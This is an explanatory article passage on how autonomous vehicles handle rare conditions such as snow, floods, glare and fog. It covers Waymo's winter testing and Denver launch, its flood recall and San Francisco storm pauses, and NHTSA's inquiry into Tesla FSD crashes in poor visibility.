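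| Winters | Share of snow, no test drives | Error in snow, no test drives | Error in snow, with test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 50% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 0.033% | 50% | 26.5% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 50% | 25.4% |

Without the test drives, the model improves only on roads where it was already good.

The company also needs snow driving to decide when to lift the restriction, because without it the company can't put a statistical upper limit on how often its cars make serious mistakes in snow. If the cars drive N miles in snow without a serious mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in N miles. Even after 50,000 miles without one, the true rate could still be as high as one every 17,000 miles or so.

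Collecting data separately from the taxi service breaks the loop. Waymo did something similar in November 2026, when it stopped selling freeway rides in every market but continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

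Such test drives are an imperfect substitute for driverless trips, because a specialist may take over just before the hardest moment, and the recording then shows how a person handled it. This matters little for training a detector, since the cameras and lidar record the same scene whoever is steering, but it matters more for judging what the car would have done alone.

### Waymo's preparations for snow

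Waymo reported in its October 2025 blog post *Creating an all-weather Driver* that its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, with regular visits to upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. It also said that over 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving had informed the design of its newest system. These figures and the description of the programme that follows are the company's own claims.

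Dividing the snow miles by the 100 million miles gives between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the top of that range matches the share of snow in the running example. The ratio is only illustrative, because the snow miles may include driving by people, while the 100 million miles do not. It also doesn't show what share of the models' training data is snow, since engineers can train on every snowy mile and only a small fraction of the clear ones.

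The absolute amount is also more impressive than the ratio. At an average of 25 mph, 50,000 miles would take 2,000 hours, about 300 times the length of the dataset that Waymo released to researchers. The value of those hours depends on how many separate storms and places they cover, and the post doesn't include those numbers.

Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar. An automatic cleaning system with heating elements keeps these sensors clear, which more training data could not do.

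Waymo also says its software can tell snow, slush, ice and normal road surface apart, and that a car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Measuring traction would distinguish ice from the wet asphalt it resembles, but only once the car is already on the ice. Waymo's cars share weather information with others in the same city, which could warn the cars behind.

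On closed courses, Waymo's engineers deliberately make the cars lose traction on ice. They use simulation to continue winter testing through the summer and to test events too rare to wait for, such as the snowfall that hit New Orleans in early 2025. The post doesn't give error rates for any kind of snow, so readers can't tell from it how far this work has succeeded.

### From winter tests to a public service in Denver

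Waymo released footage in March 2026 of its cars on slushy streets in six locations. Hunt (2026) notes in PhillyVoice that the Philadelphia clip shows a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while the cars in New York, Denver and Detroit faced tougher conditions. Waymo had started letting its software drive in Philadelphia, with a person at the wheel, only in December. The footage is also a selected sample, since a company is unlikely to publish its worst drives.

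Waymo was adjusting how it charged its electric cars in freezing temperatures, learning how each city clears and closes its roads, and looking for better places to drop off passengers when snow was piled along the kerb. These problems had little to do with recognising objects. The company said its cars could already identify snowbanks and drive around them.

Waymo encountered less snow in Denver than it might have expected. Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, reports that the winter there was warm and dry and that people still sat in the driver's seats of the company's cars. Waymo replied that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet, and that its cars had encountered lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast.

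That answer is reasonable for things that look the same everywhere, such as falling flakes or a snow-covered car, but weaker for combinations of city and weather. If the fleet has driven in Denver in dry weather and in Minneapolis in snow, it has covered both the city and the weather, but not Denver's streets in snow. Mallak and Maalouf's simulator tests showed that the effects of two such changes don't just add up, so only driving in Denver in snow would show how well the cars handle it.

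*No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported in July that fully autonomous rides in Denver were still weeks away. The first public rides began on 1 September (Blyn, 2026, *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*). Waymo was opening the service gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The winter of 2026–27 is therefore the first in which Denver has a public driverless service.

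On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* described Waymo as still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions. This could mean that Denver's taxis stop when it snows while test cars continue, or that Waymo carries passengers in light snow and tests in heavier snow. By early December, there seemed to be no published account of how the Denver taxis had handled the season's first snowfall.

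### The flood recall

So far, floods have tested Waymo's operating limits more publicly than snow has. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo then recalled the driving system in 3,791 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. The figure includes all vehicles with the affected system, whether or not they drove into water. The report's chronology describes only the car in San Antonio, although the Los Angeles Times wrote that several cars had entered flooded roads in Texas.

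On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather rules and map changes to avoid faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. No car had to go to a workshop for this. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA called the change an interim remedy and asked Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

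Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta even after the interim remedy, and the company paused its service there. A limit based on forecasts and maps works only if flood locations are predictable.

None of these reports shows that a lack of training data caused the failures. The cause field in the recall report is blank. According to the chronology, the car detected water that might be too deep and continued at reduced speed, so the mistake was in choosing what to do after detection. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that the system had too little training data to recognize deep water. A shortage of flood recordings could still have contributed if the system learned that choice from examples, but engineers could also have set a threshold badly, or the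 sensors may not have been able to measure the depth.

Floodwater poses the same difficulty as black ice, because a shallow puddle and a deep flood can look the same on the surface. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one flooded lane in a hundred is too deep, and that losing a car is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. Driving on is then about 10 times as bad as stopping, on average (0.01 × 1,000 = 10). The car should therefore stop every time, even though 99 stops out of 100 would be unnecessary. Better training data could not change this unless something in the data revealed the depth. Stopping also causes problems, because a car waiting in front of a puddle blocks the street.

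### Two pauses in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked a flooded intersection near the Panhandle park and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo had already reduced the number of cars on the road while it watched the storm. It paused the service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next morning. Engadget wrote that the pause affected only the city, but World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, says it also covered the Peninsula and the South Bay.

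Five days later, Waymo paused its service before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. The company cited the forecast of severe rain, unusually high tides and official advice to avoid unnecessary travel. World Journal adds that by then forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, though the city still feared flooding from the tides.

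The second pause was safer but gave the company less data. On 18 November, the cars recorded the rising water, and the company saw which ones got stuck. Taxis that are paused early record neither the flood nor the hours when they would have driven without trouble. If the storm turns out to be mild, the company can't tell from its own trips whether the pause was necessary. To find out, it would need test cars on some of those streets, and the data may not justify sending them into a dangerous flood.

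### Tesla's cars in glare, fog and dust

Tesla has less control over when its customers drive than Waymo has over when its fleet runs. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. If the cameras can't see well enough, software that NHTSA calls the degradation detection system has to recognise this and warn the driver in time. This software does part of what Waymo does by pausing its fleet.

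NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's FSD system in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to a more detailed engineering analysis, having by then identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million (NHTSA, 2026).

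The count of nine may be affected by selection bias. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the kind of evidence that is missing from the flood reports. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets behind two versions of Tesla's visibility software, and how many examples in each show conditions such as fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks when Tesla changed the datasets and how often the software was right and wrong, and requests ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the software. The question does not name snow, but elsewhere in the letter NHTSA asks whether Tesla's public claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" matches what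 the system can do.

The letter also quotes a post in which Tesla argues that FSD can react safely to any strange situation, however rare, because the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day. Tesla has an advantage over a taxi service that pauses in snow and fog, because many Tesla customers drive to work in those conditions. But the mileage alone doesn't show that FSD can handle every rare situation. The company still has to save and label the rare moments, and a camera blinded by the sun records little that a model could learn from.

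Even if the training data contained few examples of fog or dust, that would not prove that missing data caused the crashes. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. If glare hides the car ahead from every camera, more training data can't make it visible, although it might help the software detect the loss of visibility sooner.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August, but the agency extended the deadline for some of them in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the inquiry as still under way. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, so the number of foggy examples may never become public.
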